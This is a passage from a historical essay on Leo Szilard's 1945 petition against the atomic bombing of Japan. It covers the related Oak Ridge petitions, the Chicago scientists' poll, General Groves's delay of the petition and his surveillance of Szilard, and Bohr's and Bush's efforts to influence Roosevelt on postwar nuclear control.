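Kirstein finds the two versions strikingly similar and thinks Szilard changed little besides the tone. He is right that both were conditional, but he understates the change in the request. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) makes the opposite mistake by describing the original as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs, although Szilard allowed for exceptions from the start.

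### Oak Ridge

The physicist Eugene Wigner carried the petition to Clinton Laboratories, the research laboratory at Oak Ridge. On 13 July eighteen scientists there declared that they agreed with it in essence but wanted a different last paragraph. They asked Truman to approve the use of atomic bombs, "particularly against cities", only on three conditions:

1. Japan has had an opportunity to surrender on terms that allow it to develop peacefully.
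2. The United States has given convincing warnings that it will use a new weapon if Japan refuses.
3. The United States shares responsibility for using the bomb with its allies.

Szilard had not asked for a warning about the weapon or a share for the allies. The third condition resembles one in the Franck Report, which the eighteen had not seen, according to Kirstein.

Another Oak Ridge petition drew far more support. Gest found 67 signatures on it in the National Archives, including his own. The signers wanted the government to show the weapon's power to the peoples of the world, whatever the course of the war. They recommended that the government describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction", and let the Japanese consider what further refusal to surrender would mean. They did not say whether the demonstration should be at an uninhabited site or on a target in Japan.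 Army officers soon stopped the petitioning at Oak Ridge. Otherwise, more people might have signed.

Two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition to the laboratory's administration. They argued that soldiers risking their lives for the nation were entitled to the weapons designed for them, and that the Army should use the bomb at once "if we can save even a handful of American lives". They saw no point in moral arguments about something as immoral as war, and they thought they spoke for most Americans, especially parents with children at the front. They also complained that Szilard's petition endangered the project's security.

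They misread Szilard as saying that the country should set the moral issue aside if practical necessity demanded it, and should use the bomb if "the nation's life were endangered". Kirstein calls their summary accurate, but Szilard had made any use of the bomb conditional on Japan refusing publicly stated terms, and had said nothing about the nation's life. The misreading helped their case because they could answer that the soldiers were part of the nation and were already in danger.

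The counterpetition's strongest point is that delay would lead to more deaths. Szilard agreed in his petition that the war had to end quickly, but he did not discuss how many people might die while Japan considered the surrender terms. Parker and Ballantine were less successful as forecasters. They wrote that new weapons become everyday implements of war and predicted that future generations would treat this one "with less and less regard", but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

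Parker also wrote to Compton on 16 July, in a letter that Kirstein cites as one of the first documents to advocate using the bomb as a diplomatic weapon against the Soviet Union. Parker hoped that an impressive victory would help "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego". Szilard was also thinking about Russia after the war, but he expected the bomb's use to have the opposite effect. Ballantine soon had doubts, and in September he signed an Oak Ridge petition criticizing Groves for publicly dismissing the danger that other countries would build bombs.

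### Why nobody signed at Los Alamos

Szilard hoped the physicist Edward Teller would circulate the petition at Los Alamos. Teller said in a later interview, quoted by the museum, that he had meant to do so until Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in "political pressure of that kind" and knew too little about it. Teller said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention".

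At the time, he gave a different account in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), telling Szilard, "I decided to do nothing." He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the things they were working on were so terrible that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls." He said he had joined the project because its problems interested him. The published copy is dated 4 July, the same day as Szilard's cover letter, which is too soon for an answer by mail. But Teller refers to an earlier discussion between them, so he may have been answering that.

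Wellerstein writes in *martian perspectives* (2012) that Teller occasionally claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, and suggests that Teller may have wished this were true. Gest also doubts the claim, citing the historian Martin Sherwin, who found signs that Teller and Oppenheimer had never disagreed about the bombing.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Oppenheimer could have given his advice before Teller wrote to Szilard, and the words Teller attributed to him are close to the Scientific Panel's June statement, signed by Oppenheimer, that its members had no special competence in politics. So Oppenheimer probably did advise against circulating the petition. Teller is much less likely to have needed persuading, since in July 1945 he presented the decision as his own and gave his own reasons for it.

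Some histories say that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found no evidence of a ruling. Either way, there was no sheet for anyone else at Los Alamos to sign. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, though she felt that the military had made its decision long before.

### How many people signed

The 3 July version received 59 signatures, although Szilard later remembered about 53. Published totals for the 17 July version range from about 60 to 155.

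The best count of signatures on Szilard's petition is 70, including his own. Kirstein explains that the signatures are spread over nine copies, each with two to fourteen names, so anyone working from an incomplete set gets a lower number. Szilard gave the figure as 67 at least four times in 1945, and a receipt kept with his copy records the same number. He may have counted before the last names came in. Atomic Archive's copy gives 68. The edition of Szilard's recollections also gives 68, based on the signatures on a copy returned to him in 1957. The figure of 69 that occasionally appears probably leaves out Szilard.

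Kirstein is astonished that two historians, Kai Bird and Lawrence Lifschultz, put the number of signatures at 155. They probably added the 70 signatures from Chicago to the 18 and 67 on the two Oak Ridge petitions, which makes 155. Gest's total for the same three petitions is about 152, using Szilard's figure of 67 for Chicago. Kirstein's own total of 157 includes Parker and Ballantine, who were protesting against the petition.

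Szilard's papers list 21 signers of the 3 July version, and six of them are missing from the final list, including the chemist Warren Johnson and the biologist Raymond Zirkle. At least 76 people in Chicago therefore signed one version or the other. Some of the six may have found the softer final text too weak, or they may have been away that week.

The final list includes an assistant director of the laboratory, the head of its biology division, and Wigner, but many signers were junior. Eleven had "junior" in their job titles and nine more were research assistants. Franck did not sign, and only two of the seven members of his committee did, Szilard and the physician James Nickson.

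### Whether anyone opposed the bomb unconditionally

Kirstein mainly argues that none of these scientists wrote that they rejected every use of the bomb on Japan. He blames Compton for the impression that some did. Compton wrote in July that Szilard had first sought signatures for "no use of the new weapons in this war" and repeated the claim in his memoirs.

On the texts Kirstein is right. Each petition left Truman a way to use the bomb:

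| Text | Signers | What had to happen before the bomb's use |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 3 July | 59 | Public terms, a chance to surrender, and a new look at the question if Japan refused |
| Oak Ridge, 13 July | 18 | Acceptable terms, a warning about a new weapon, and shared responsibility with the allies |
| Oak Ridge, undated | 67 | A description and demonstration of the bomb, then a chance to surrender |
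| Chicago, 17 July | 70 | Detailed public terms, a refusal by Japan, and a moral decision by Truman |
| Oak Ridge counterpetition | 2 | Nothing |

The petitions' conditions could make a large practical difference. On 26 July the Allies published terms at Potsdam that included occupation, disarmament and a promise that Japanese soldiers could return home to peaceful lives. Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. Szilard could have objected that the terms lacked detail, since they did not mention the emperor, but his central condition had more or less been met. Truman could therefore have granted the first part of the 17 July petition and still bombed Hiroshima when he did. Either Oak Ridge petition would have required him to wait, because the United States had not warned Japan about a new weapon or demonstrated one.

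This supports Kirstein's view that the petition was milder than its reputation suggests. But he goes too far when he says that Szilard did not significantly depart from government policy. In mid-July, that policy was to attack as early as possible without warning. Szilard also asked for more than a sequence of steps, since he wanted Truman to face the moral question again if Japan refused to surrender.

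A petition also does not reliably show the strongest opinions among its signers. Szilard softened his to attract names, and people who wanted a stronger one could still sign it. His cover letter asked for opposition to the bomb on moral grounds "in the present phase of the war" and did not repeat the petition's exceptions. At least one copy carried a postscript telling people to read the letter before signing. Chicago also had unconditional opponents, who appear in the poll.

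### The Chicago poll

Compton wrote to Farrington Daniels, a chemist who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, and suggested a poll on how to use the bomb. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he handed extracts from Compton's letter, marked secret, to eight section chiefs in person. The chiefs showed the questions individually to "some of the members of their group". Each person read five numbered options and put the number of the one closest to his view in an envelope. All the voting took place in one afternoon, and Daniels had every copy of the questions destroyed.

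He left out the Patent Division and the Argonne Laboratory, the reactor site outside Chicago. About two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted, so roughly 225 people were eligible. A 2008 history of the poll by a bookseller, JF Ptak Science Books, gives about 250.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
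| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly in an experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |
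| Total | 150 | 100% |

The poll probably took place on Thursday 12 July. Daniels's memorandum dates it to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday. Thursday 19 July would also fit the weekday, but most histories give 12 July, and JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the Trinity test on 16 July. "18" is also an easy slip for "12". The voters therefore answered after Szilard had begun circulating the first version of his petition and before he finished the second.

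### How both sides could cite the same votes

Anyone could find support in these numbers by choosing which options to add together:

- **85% did not choose immediate military use.** Options 2 to 5 received 127 votes.
- **87% accepted military use eventually.** Options 1 to 3 received 131 votes, although many of these voters wanted to give Japan another chance first.
- **72% wanted some kind of demonstration before full use.** Options 2 and 3 received 108 votes.
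- **61% favored using the bomb in combat.** Options 1 and 2 received 92 votes, and the claim holds only if a "military demonstration in Japan" means an attack.
- **13% opposed any military use.** Options 4 and 5 received 19 votes.

Colonel Nichols, the Army's district engineer, gave the "bottom line" in his 1987 memoirs as 61% in favor of using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest objects to this reading and prefers the 72% one, which *U.S. News and World Report* had printed in 1960. No option had a majority, but when Washington asked Compton for his opinion, he said "My vote is with the majority" and added that the bomb should be used no more drastically than necessary.

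The dispute is over how to interpret the 69 votes for option 2. "Military demonstration" could be a euphemism for bombing a city, but Kirstein points out that it could also mean a limited attack on a military target. On the harshest reading, the Army carried out option 2 on 6 August, when it destroyed Hiroshima, which had an important military headquarters. Truman threatened more attacks, and Japan had three days to respond before the bombing of Nagasaki.

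Options 3 and 4 call for an "experimental" demonstration, so most voters probably expected a "military" one to hit a real target. But option 2 distinguishes the demonstration from "full use", so someone could reasonably have chosen it while picturing an attack on an isolated naval base, and have been horrified by Hiroshima. The Interim Committee's plan is closest to option 1. I would accept 61% as the share willing to see some kind of attack, but it is not evidence that 61% supported the attack that took place.

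### What the poll can show

Two of these readings hold no matter what the roughly 75 people who did not vote would have chosen. If all of them had favored immediate military use, Option 1 would have had 98 supporters out of 225, or 44%, which is still a minority. If all of them had opposed any military use, the 131 who accepted it would still have been 58%. Both results also hold, barely, if 250 people were eligible. The 61% and 72% majorities might not hold, because nonvoters could have brought either below half.

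So most of the eligible scientists in Chicago did not choose to leave the bomb's first use entirely to military judgment, and most accepted that the United States might eventually use it in the war. This is consistent with the petitions, which were also conditional. Szilard therefore had more support than his 70 signatures suggest, and an outright ban had less.

The poll's finer details are less reliable. The section chiefs chose whom to ask, and the request came from the voters' employer, although the ballots were anonymous. No option included publishing surrender terms, as Szilard wanted, or giving a specific warning. Option 1 mentioned casualties among American forces but not among Japanese civilians, and no option mentioned a city. The voters also did not know what targets the Army had picked or how many bombs it would have.

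The poll is very limited evidence of opinion across the project. It covered a few hundred of well over 100,000 workers, all at one laboratory where staff had more time for second thoughts than at most others. Most of the other workers could not have answered the question, because compartmentalization kept them from knowing they were helping to build a bomb. Even the staff at nearby Argonne could not vote, although at least one of them, the physicist David Hill, signed the petition.

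Petitions at Oak Ridge drew 85 signatures for setting conditions on the bomb's use and two for using it immediately. These counts don't show what percentage of people there held each view, because a petition records only those who agree with it and are willing to sign their names. There are no numbers for Los Alamos, where scientists knew more than anyone in Chicago about what the bomb would do.

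## How General Groves handled the objections

Szilard had tried more than once to reach a president without going through the Army. General Groves insisted that this petition go up the chain of command, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Szilard handed it to Arthur Compton on 19 July 1945. He included six unsigned copies and put the signed one in a separate envelope, asking that only people authorized to open the president's mail open it. Kirstein, who traced the petition's route through the Army's files, explains that Szilard wanted to conceal the signers' names.

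### Thirteen days in the chain of command

| Date | Step | How long the recipient kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Szilard gives the petition to Compton | 5 days |
| 24 July | Compton sends it to Colonel Nichols with a memorandum | 1 day |
| 25 July | Nichols sends it to Groves by military police courier, in a packet of ten petitions and letters from Chicago and Oak Ridge | 7 days |
| 1 August | Groves sends the packet to Stimson's office | It stays there |

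Compton kept the petition almost as long as Groves did, which accounts that blame only Groves tend to leave out.

On 25 July, the day Nichols sent the packet, the Army Air Force received Groves's order to attack. The order allowed it to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather was good enough after about 3 August, and more bombs as soon as they were ready. The petition therefore reached Groves too late to influence the order, and he passed it on two days before the earliest date for an attack.

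Distance does not explain why Groves held the packet for a week. He later recalled that when Stimson once demanded a report immediately, it arrived from Groves's office across the river in 15 to 20 minutes. Groves could also reach Stimson at the Potsdam conference in Germany. He sent him a message there asking yet again for permission to bomb Kyoto, and Stimson refused almost immediately. Groves may have been waiting for Stimson to come home, or he may have wanted the packet to arrive too late, and the dates fit both explanations.

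Stimson was back from Potsdam by 1 August, as Kirstein says, although the museum places him still in Europe with Truman. On 30 July he cabled Truman from Washington to get approval for the statement the White House would release after the first bombing. Truman did not return until 7 August.

This affects how far to trust the rest of the museum's account, which says that an assistant filed the petition as "Secret" and that neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. An official who was there supports the claim about Truman, but the claim about Stimson is less certain because Stimson was in town when the packet reached his office.

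### What Compton and Nichols told their superiors

In his memorandum of 24 July, Compton told Nichols that Szilard had first sought signatures for a request not to use the bomb in the war at all. Compton added in his memoirs that other scientists had rejected this request, which forced Szilard to rewrite the petition "so as to approve use of the weapons" after a suitable warning and a chance to surrender.

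Nichols largely repeated Compton's account to Groves the next day. He wrote that "the more informed individuals" in Chicago had refused to sign the first version because they supported the existing plans for using the bomb, and that Szilard had changed the text to get signatures.

Some of this was true. Szilard did soften his petition to attract names, and Kirstein even thinks that Compton and Nichols described the final version better than Szilard did, since Szilard told Compton that it dealt only with the moral issue. But the two summaries changed what the signers had said:

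- **The first version was not a ban.** It also left Truman a way to use the bomb, and 59 people signed it, so it was hardly a failure.
- **The final version did not approve of using the bomb.** The signers conceded only that the country might find itself forced to use it if Japan refused to surrender.
- **The signers did not ask for a warning about the bomb,** as some at Oak Ridge did, but for surrender terms.
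- **Compton and Nichols left out the second request,** that Truman personally weigh the moral question even if Japan refused.

Nichols's remark about "present plans" is the hardest to defend. Compton had briefed his staff in June, but people in Chicago did not know the targets, the date or the number of bombs, so they could not have supported the plans as they stood in late July. The remark also implied that anyone who signed was poorly informed. If so, it was largely because the Army restricted what they could know.

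Nichols had hoped that Compton would also summarize the Oak Ridge papers, which had come through the laboratory's director, Martin Whitaker, but Compton wrote only about those from Chicago. The omission mattered because the two Oak Ridge petitions, unlike Szilard's, set conditions that the Potsdam terms of 26 July did not come close to meeting.

Anyone who opened the packet could have corrected the summaries' errors in ten minutes by reading the full petitions inside. The packet almost certainly included the 3 July version of Szilard's petition, which Kirstein thinks Compton added without asking him. The summaries could do serious harm only if busy officials read them instead of the petitions.

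### "No useful purpose"

The explanation for what happened in Stimson's office comes from R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's recording secretary. In a memorandum of 24 May 1946, he stated that Truman never saw the scientists' papers. According to an undated set of talking points, "no useful purpose would be served" by sending the papers to the White House, particularly since the president was abroad. The talking points were prepared for Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, to use with the White House press secretary. Kirstein attributes them to Arneson because whole passages match his memorandum word for word.

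Truman's absence at Potsdam is a poor reason, because the War Department could reach him about the bomb when it wanted to. While there, he received the news of the Trinity test and, on 31 July, answered Stimson's cable about the press statement.

Arneson also thought the petition unnecessary because the scientists already had representatives on the Scientific Panel. He wrongly described the final version as a plea not to use the bomb in the present war. Compton had described the same text as approving the bomb's use.

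The talking points do not name whoever decided to keep the papers back. Harrison, who handled atomic matters for Stimson, is the most likely candidate, though Stimson could have made the decision himself. The talking points are also weak evidence of what anyone was thinking on 1 August 1945, because Arneson wrote his memorandum ten months later. By then the Army had to answer critics, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had published the Franck Report about three weeks earlier. A week after the memorandum, Major General F. L. Parks mentioned a petition by "some sixty scientists" in a letter to the pacifist A. J. Muste.

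The signers could easily have believed that Truman had read their petition. In February 1948 Compton and Farrington Daniels, who had run the Chicago poll, wrote in the *Bulletin* that the documents had gone to the White House.

Several people were responsible for what happened to the petition, although Groves usually gets all the blame. Compton and Nichols misreported it, although they passed on the text. Compton and Groves together delayed it by twelve days. Someone in Stimson's office suppressed it by deciding that the president would not see a letter addressed to him. The museum says that Groves made every effort to keep the petition from Truman. He may have wanted to, but the dates show that he held it for a week and then sent it to his civilian superior.

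### The file on Szilard

Groves targeted Szilard personally. Their quarrel was nearly three years old by then and had started over secrecy and obedience, not over using the bomb against Japan.

In October 1942 Compton tried to move Szilard out of the Chicago project and feared that Szilard would simply leave. Groves drafted a letter for the Secretary of War to send to the Attorney General, asking him to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reproduces the draft, dated 28 October 1942, from the Army's files with its handwritten edits. Wellerstein's footnote gives the year as 1944, but that must be a slip, because Szilard became an American citizen in March 1943 and could not have been an enemy alien after that.

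Compton and Szilard reached an agreement, and nobody sent the letter. Groves also considered interning Hans Halban, a nuclear physicist from France, but as far as Wellerstein knows, he never interned anyone this way. William Lanouette, Szilard's biographer, commented under the article that Groves remembered taking the matter to the Secretary of War's office, which would mean he was serious about it.

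Army agents followed Szilard instead. In June 1943 Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". He reasoned that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. By that reasoning, no amount of innocent behavior could have cleared Szilard. According to the researcher Gene Dannen, also in a comment on Wellerstein's article, agents searched Szilard's rooms and monitored his mail and phone calls without warrants.

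The government also wanted Szilard's patents on the chain reaction. Minutes from August 1943, published by the National Security Archive, show officials agreeing to pay him about $25,000 "for reasons of security". They thought a court might overturn the patents, but only after long proceedings. They wanted a sum that would settle the matter without resentment. According to Dannen, Groves made Szilard choose between his patents and his job.

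In a memorandum of 1 June 1945, Groves called Szilard untrustworthy and loyal to nobody but himself, and claimed to have kept him on a large salary "solely for security reasons". Dannen doubts that this was ever a deliberate policy, and Lanouette points out that Groves took Szilard off the payroll during the patent talks. But the idea of employing a scientist to keep him under control did exist at the top of the project. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush had written that he would rather take in Arthur Compton than leave him "entirely without control". According to Wellerstein, the Navy would not clear Compton because he had signed too many questionable petitions.

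On 4 July 1945 Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had employed Szilard at Oxford before the war. Groves asked what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. He wrote that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security, and that he himself was collecting all the facts "to prevent any unjustified action". Dannen (1995) published the letter and the reply in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, and notes that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had given away secrets.

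Cherwell answered on 12 July that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". He had asked Szilard about a point from their work at Oxford, and Szilard had refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government. Szilard had complained that the Americans took compartmentalization too far, but he had mostly worried about how to prevent an arms race. Cherwell admitted he hadn't taken this very seriously.

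Both letters predate the Trinity test, although the museum places this search for evidence after the bombings. Groves asked about only one conversation, but Mitchell (2021), in *The First Nuclear Protest*, describes him as seeking advice on how to combat Szilard and his colleagues. The petition may not have prompted Groves's letter. Szilard wrote his cover letter to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos the same day, and Groves had been assembling his case since at least the start of June, shortly after Szilard took his concerns to James Byrnes. Cherwell gave Groves nothing to use, and Groves brought no charge.

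### Pressure on the other scientists

Groves had complained to the Interim Committee on 31 May that the program had suffered from the start from scientists of doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes the minutes, which have an item on "undesirable scientists". The committee agreed that the project should get rid of these scientists but could not do so until the Army had used the bomb or, at the earliest, tested it.

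The meeting took place eleven days before the date of the Franck Report, so the plan to remove some of the scientists was not a response to the report or to the petition. The minutes give no names. The four members of the Scientific Panel, who were supposed to represent the scientists, attended the meeting and so knew what their superiors planned. Compton briefed his staff in Chicago two days later.

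The Army stopped people from circulating the petition at Oak Ridge, saying it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. The description was fair, since the petition's first paragraph said outright that atomic bombs were in the Army's hands, and most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. Still, the Army could have allowed a safer way of collecting opinions, such as the secret poll Daniels ran in Chicago the same month.

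The Army later compiled lists of the people who had signed the 17 July petition, so Szilard's separate envelope had not kept their names from it. Two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, are in the same archive file as the petition. They sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date someone left the project. According to a handwritten note of 2 July 1947, one of the lists summarizes what the Chicago files held on each person.

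In his notes to the online text of Szilard's petition, Dannen concludes that the Army used the lists to retaliate against the signers. Kirstein finds that surveillance continued but sees no evidence of a purge. The museum says that most signers did not continue working on weapons after the war, many because they could not get a security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

Kirstein's reading is safer. A list of names with leaving dates would be useful for punishing people, but also for handing the project over to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over in January 1947. The handover may still have harmed the signers. In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, that he had cleared some people despite considerable doubt about their character, associations and loyalty. If the museum has figures behind "few" and "many",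 they would need to be compared with figures for Chicago scientists who didn't sign, since most of the laboratory's staff were going back to universities anyway.

The only specific claim of reprisal concerns Szilard. Lanouette says that Groves arranged behind the scenes for the project not to renew Szilard's contract in the spring of 1946.

The petition remained classified until the early 1960s, according to Mitchell. This was reasonable before Hiroshima, because the text revealed the bomb's existence, but afterwards it held no technical secrets. The closest thing to one was a sentence saying that the power of future bombs had almost no limit, which might have bothered the censor who removed a similar hint from the Franck Report. He could have cut that sentence and released the rest. By keeping the whole text secret, the Army mainly kept Americans from reading what its scientists had asked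 for.

### Groves's reasons

Groves had a serious case for secrecy. He later said that its main purpose was to make the first attack a complete surprise, and he thought the surprise was one reason Japan surrendered so quickly. If Japan had learned of the bomb in July, its air defenses might have attacked any lone bomber, and a petition passed around two or three sites could leak. The project did have spies, but Fuchs and Hall were at Los Alamos, where nobody circulated the petition, and years of watching Szilard did nothing to catch them.

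By Groves's count, the United States was losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific. He believed no officer facing such losses could start to wonder whether to use a weapon that might end the war. At that rate, more than 3,000 Americans would have died during the thirteen days the petition spent in the chain of command. The petition set no time limit for Japan's answer.

Groves also said that the decision to use the bomb belonged to the president, not him. This is a good answer to anyone who blames him for the bombing, but it doesn't justify how he handled the petition. The signers had addressed it to the president, and if the decision was Truman's, Groves had no reason to hold the petition for a week while bombs were on their way to the Pacific.

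Groves tried to keep the scientists content. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he recalled lunches at downtown hotels that were meant to build goodwill. Nobody could discuss the work there because they were in public. Afterwards his officer in Chicago would report that Eugene Wigner seemed much happier, until Szilard dropped in at Wigner's office and undid the effect within ten minutes. Groves told this as a story about Szilard, but it also suggests that he saw Wigner's complaints mainly as a morale problem that a pleasant lunch could fix without anyone discussing them.

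Arneson made the strongest procedural argument, that the scientists already had a voice through the Scientific Panel. This had some basis, since the Panel had told the government on 16 June that its colleagues disagreed about using the bomb. But the Interim Committee acted on the Panel's advice on 21 June, weeks before anyone wrote a petition. The government had also chosen the Panel's four members, who favored using the bomb.

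The petition could have been put before the Interim Committee, which met in Washington on 19 July, the day Szilard handed it to Compton. Harrison chaired the meeting, and Groves attended, as did Compton's brother Karl, a committee member. But the petition was still in Chicago, and the committee discussed a future research program that it wanted the Panel to study.

### Would it have mattered if Truman had read it?

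Truman would almost certainly have bombed Hiroshima anyway. He relied on the advice of Stimson, who "never really wavered" about using the bomb, Arneson recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. Arneson also called the gathering of opinions "rigmarole". The Interim Committee's official task, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, was to study wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation, but not whether to use the bomb. Kirstein notes that Truman may have read one letter against the bomb, from a project engineer named O. C. Brewster, but it did not change his plans.

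Historians disagree about how much of a decision Truman made. In Burr's summary, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made a real one, choosing between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls it a decision not to override existing plans. A petition is more likely to sway a president who is weighing options than one who is letting a plan proceed, but it could also prompt the second to reconsider. Judging by the evidence from that summer, Bernstein and Norris seem closer to the truth, and 70 signatures from a Chicago laboratory would have carried little weight against the advice of Stimson, Byrnes and the Scientific Panel.

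Prompt delivery could still have affected some smaller questions. If a courier had left Chicago on 19 July, the petition could have reached Potsdam while the Allies were still settling the surrender terms they published on the 26th. The signers wanted those terms spelled out in detail, but they did not mention the emperor, whose future was the detail Japan's leaders cared about most.

Truman also seems to have misunderstood the target. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children, and that the target would be purely military. Perhaps he was reassuring himself, but if he believed it, he could have learned otherwise from the packet then on its way to Groves. The eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge had written of using atomic bombs "particularly against cities". The first version of Szilard's petition had said that this was what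 the bombs were for, but he cut that sentence from the version he meant Truman to read.

Delivering the petition to Truman would have had its best chance of affecting the use of the second bomb. The order of 25 July let the Air Force drop further bombs as they became ready without asking him again, and it bombed Nagasaki under that order. The petition's signers had asked the president to decide such questions himself. On 10 August, a day after Nagasaki, he did take back control, and the Army could not drop a third bomb without his express authority. If he had seen the petition a week earlier, he might have done so sooner.

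## Other ways of objecting: private access, resignation and public campaigning

Szilard's petition went up the Army's chain of command and got no farther than Stimson's office. If the chain of command was the obstacle, people who bypassed it should have had more success. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, put his case in person to Churchill and Roosevelt a year before anyone in Chicago wrote a petition. Vannevar Bush could see Stimson almost whenever he liked. An engineer in New York wrote to the president, and a physicist at Los Alamos left the project.

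### Bohr's two interviews

Bohr feared a nuclear arms race after the war, but he did not ask anyone to stop building the bomb. According to Gosling, he knew that the Russians had been aware of the Manhattan Project since 1942 and was convinced that they would do everything they could to catch up. Byers writes that he wanted to share the technology openly with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as a step towards international control.

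Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, arranged for Bohr to see the president. In Byers's account, which probably has the order wrong, Roosevelt listened with sympathy and wanted to know what Churchill thought, so Bohr went to London, where Churchill angrily turned him down. Most histories say Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in late August, and Bush, writing on 22 September, understood that Frankfurter had approached the president only a few weeks before. If Bohr saw Roosevelt last, the president's sympathy meant very little, because within a month he had signed a paper against Bohr.

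Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on that paper in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Its three short clauses, which include no reasons, appear in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) ("tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project). They rejected the idea of telling the world about the project with a view to international control. They agreed that their countries would keep working together after Japan's defeat. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr, to make sure he was responsible for "no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

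Hardly anyone in Washington knew what Roosevelt and Churchill had signed. Roosevelt showed the paper to none of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, and Truman had not heard of it when he took office. After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find an authenticated text, so Stimson asked the British for one. Churchill sent him a photostat by trusted officer, according to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The State Department's printed edition of that photostat replaces the clause about Bohr with a row of dots.

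On 22 September, a few days after Hyde Park, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House without telling him the subject. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president was "very much disturbed" about security. Roosevelt wanted to know how far Bohr had been let into the project, whether anyone trusted him, and how Frankfurter knew about it. Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, vouched for Bohr. Groves, who never spoke as well of Szilard, did the same the next day, agreeing with Bush that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work.

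Bush also noted what he believed, from second-hand information, Bohr had proposed: immediate disclosure, using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war, with the two countries keeping the peace on that basis. The last part is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted, and much closer to what Roosevelt and Churchill had just agreed. Bush was one of the best-informed men in the government, yet Bohr's argument had been reversed by the time it reached him. Frankfurter had passed on Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944 and setting out his case, before the interview, but Bush did not mention it in his record of the meeting.

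After learning of Bohr's failure, Albert Einstein suggested that they both write to leading scientists they knew in the main countries. According to Byers, Bohr refused because he thought they should follow the wartime security rules. The president had already ordered enquiries into whether Bohr could be trusted to follow them.

### Bush and Conant hold back

Bush misunderstood Bohr, although he agreed with much of what Bohr was saying. On 19 September, Bush and James Conant had contacted Stimson about the need to release selected information after the war. At the White House three days later, Bush learned that Roosevelt favored a complete exchange with Britain, apparently on the basis that the two countries would use the bomb jointly or not at all. Bush thought this could badly damage relations with Russia, but he did not say so because Cherwell was in the room and he had not yet been able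 to advise the president privately. He said only that he hoped the Russians would join in open scientific publication after the war.

The conversation lasted about an hour and a half. No dissenting scientist in Chicago ever had a comparable conversation, but Bush left without stating his main objection.

Bush may have missed another chance that day. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written on 23 September, he added a point he had left out of his first record by mistake. Roosevelt had asked whether the United States should actually use the bomb against the Japanese, or only threaten to, with a full-scale test at home. The president raised this himself, nearly nine months before the Franck Report. Bush answered that the question had many sides and could wait. His reasoning had some merit, since an empty threat would do harm and there was no bomb yet to back one up. Roosevelt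 agreed to postpone the question, and died less than seven months later.

Bush's letter to Conant also explains some of his caution. The two men advised the president on technical matters and on the wartime handling of the project. They did not normally advise him on foreign relations, and he had not asked them to. Bush's solution was to tell the people who did have that job to insist on giving their advice "even if it is not called for".

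Bush saw Stimson on 25 September and recorded the talk in another memorandum to Conant, which Atomic Archive publishes under the same title. Bush warned that an American and British monopoly might push Russia into extraordinary secret efforts of its own and lead to a clash perhaps twenty years later. Stimson seemed largely to agree, but he was very pessimistic about getting Roosevelt to listen long enough. Stimson thought they should try anyway, even if they only "make the record complete", and he gladly accepted Bush's offer of a short statement.

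Bush and Conant finished their memorandum on 30 September. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organization whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military installation in the world. According to Burr, they also raised the possibility of hydrogen bombs, which would be enormously more powerful. The historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg think the two men wrote the memorandum to persuade senior officials to drop Roosevelt's belief that the monopoly would last.

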